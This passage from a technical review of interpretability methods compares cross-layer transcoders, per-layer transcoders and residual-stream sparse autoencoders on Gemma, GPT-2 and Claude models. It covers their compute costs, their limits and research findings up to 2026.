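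For the same reason, the success of cross-layer transcoders is not evidence that several layers compute features jointly. A single latent can replace a chain of layers that amplify a feature just as well as it can replace layers that compute the feature together.

The graphs have other limits. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all the MLPs at once, without error corrections, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one token over another. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to the model's knowledge that the year was 1945.

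### What the extra compute buys

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B on 1 billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. By the formula 12FD, an autoencoder with the same number of latents, trained on the residual stream at one layer, would take 5.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a seventh as many. Anthropic's first reason for using the stream in 2024 was to save compute, which evidently mattered less once the aim was to trace circuits. But the width argument still applied, because a cross-layer transcoder reads and predicts only vectors as wide as the stream. Predicting that model's neurons instead would have made the decoder four times as large.

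A cross-layer transcoder's decoder needs weights for every pair of layers, so the memory and computation required grow quickly with the model's depth. That is probably why Gemma Scope 2 has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. McDougall and colleagues could reduce the computation by skipping inactive latents, but they still had to split the decoder weights across many devices.

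Outside Anthropic, it is less clear how much better cross-layer transcoders are than per-layer ones. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a replication, mainly on GPT-2, by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better even with the same number of parameters, but per-layer ones were "not dramatically worse". The researchers still consider it an open question why the cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the model.

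They also tested skip connections as a substitute that needs less compute. On GPT-2, these improved reconstruction but not the replacement score, possibly because they pass errors from earlier layers on to later ones. McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections improved attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B, but they tested only one prompt and used a different measure.

### Circuits made only of residual-stream latents

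In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) tried to trace circuits without returning to the MLP. They used only four residual-stream autoencoders, about ten layers apart. An earlier method needed three per layer, which would be 240 for an 80-layer model. For each task, they searched for a small set of latents that preserved the model's performance when they fixed all the others at their average values. One circuit kept 95 percent of the performance with fewer than 20 latents. They defend using the residual stream on the grounds that later layers depend only on it.

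One task involved a short Python program that looks up a name in a table of ages. If the name is missing, Python prints an error message that starts with "Traceback". The circuit relied heavily on latents that detect repeated words, which suggested that the model was checking whether the name had appeared before, not whether it could be looked up. Caples and colleagues therefore reversed the table, so that the name still appeared but looking it up would cause an error. The model gave a probability of 66 percent to a number and less than 8 percent to "Traceback".

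In the online discussion that followed, one critic accepted the use of the residual stream but objected to skipping layers. The critic argued that a dictionary on the last layer alone could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly while giving almost no insight into how the model computed it. Skipping layers could also miss important intermediate features, the critic said, and crosscoders might be a better compromise. Caples and colleagues agreed that their circuits can miss how and when the model computes something, but maintained that it is still useful to know the important representations at a few bottlenecks and what changes between them.

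The critic is right that a high score can't settle the matter, because a good enough dictionary on the stream would pass the test at any depth. The reversed table is better evidence for the defenders, because the circuit led to a correct prediction about the model that wasn't obvious. But the circuit doesn't explain how the model detects repeated words, which happens somewhere between the dictionaries.

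The method works less well when the model mainly carries information forward. In another task, the model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The name has to pass through all four autoencoders, so each needs a latent for it, even where the layers in between do nothing to it. Caples and colleagues found so many name latents that the circuit was hard to analyse. A cross-layer transcoder is meant to avoid this repetition.

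### The sites in use in 2026

Anthropic still uses both kinds of dictionary. In October 2025, its Transformer Circuits Thread described latents for things like eyes that respond to words and to drawings made of text characters or code. The latents came from autoencoders on a middle layer, in models from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's June 2026 notes describe a way to summarise long conversations. Researchers in its fellows program averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one speaker's turn, at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and trained an autoencoder on the averages. In one test conversation, the chatbot wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active latents in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent in the new one responded to wrong answers in number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged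 the new latents the better description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time using the new latents, compared with 95 percent using ordinary ones.

A month earlier, Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to predict which latents would change a model's behaviour. Two latents that responded to the colour green looked almost identical, but suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. The links between latents explained why: the ineffective one mostly fed into latents for numerical colour codes. Across ten groups of similar latents, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the effective latent somewhat higher when it could see these links, and its average score improved from 0.46 to 0.38 (0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5).

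Anthropic's practice therefore resembles Google's advice, which is to use autoencoders to find out what a model represents and transcoders to work out how one feature leads to another. Google DeepMind has not replaced Gemma Scope 2, and McDougall and colleagues write that they are more interested in using existing kinds of autoencoder than in inventing new ones.

Others are working on both residual-stream dictionaries and transcoders. Suresh and colleagues used only residual-stream dictionaries and called the stream the "main thoroughfare" for information in a transformer. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* offers a residual-stream dictionary of 131,000 latents for a single layer of Gemma 4 31B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) is about how transcoders at different layers should share a limited number of active latents.

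Many of these papers reuse dictionaries from a few teams, whose decisions about what to release thus determine which sites many others study. A count of papers would therefore exaggerate the support for any site. Suresh and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, OpenAI and Qwen-Scope. The public software for attribution graphs at first supported only per-layer transcoders, including those from Gemma Scope.

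The most serious challenge to current practice comes from research on the MLP, the site Anthropic moved away from in 2024. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found that many latents were close copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3, these copies accounted for 58 percent of all latent activations in the 1B model and 83 percent in the 27B model. They were usually much rarer in early layers.

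The researchers also tried using the neurons themselves, keeping only the most active ones on each token and correcting the MLP's output with one trained linear map. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the reconstruction error was higher. This is an argument for studying neurons directly, without a dictionary, and not for training autoencoders on them as Anthropic did in 2023.

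Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that the copies are the only latents that reliably reappear when a transcoder is retrained from a different random seed. This holds fairly well for small transcoders. With 32,000 latents, 78 percent of the latents that reappeared were copies of neurons. With a million, only 48 percent were, so large transcoders seem to find other stable structure.

Transcoder latents also detect very specific features much better than neurons do. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether that unit's strongest example contained it. The example contained the phrase 76 percent of the time for transcoder latents and almost never for neurons in ordinary models. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20 percent.
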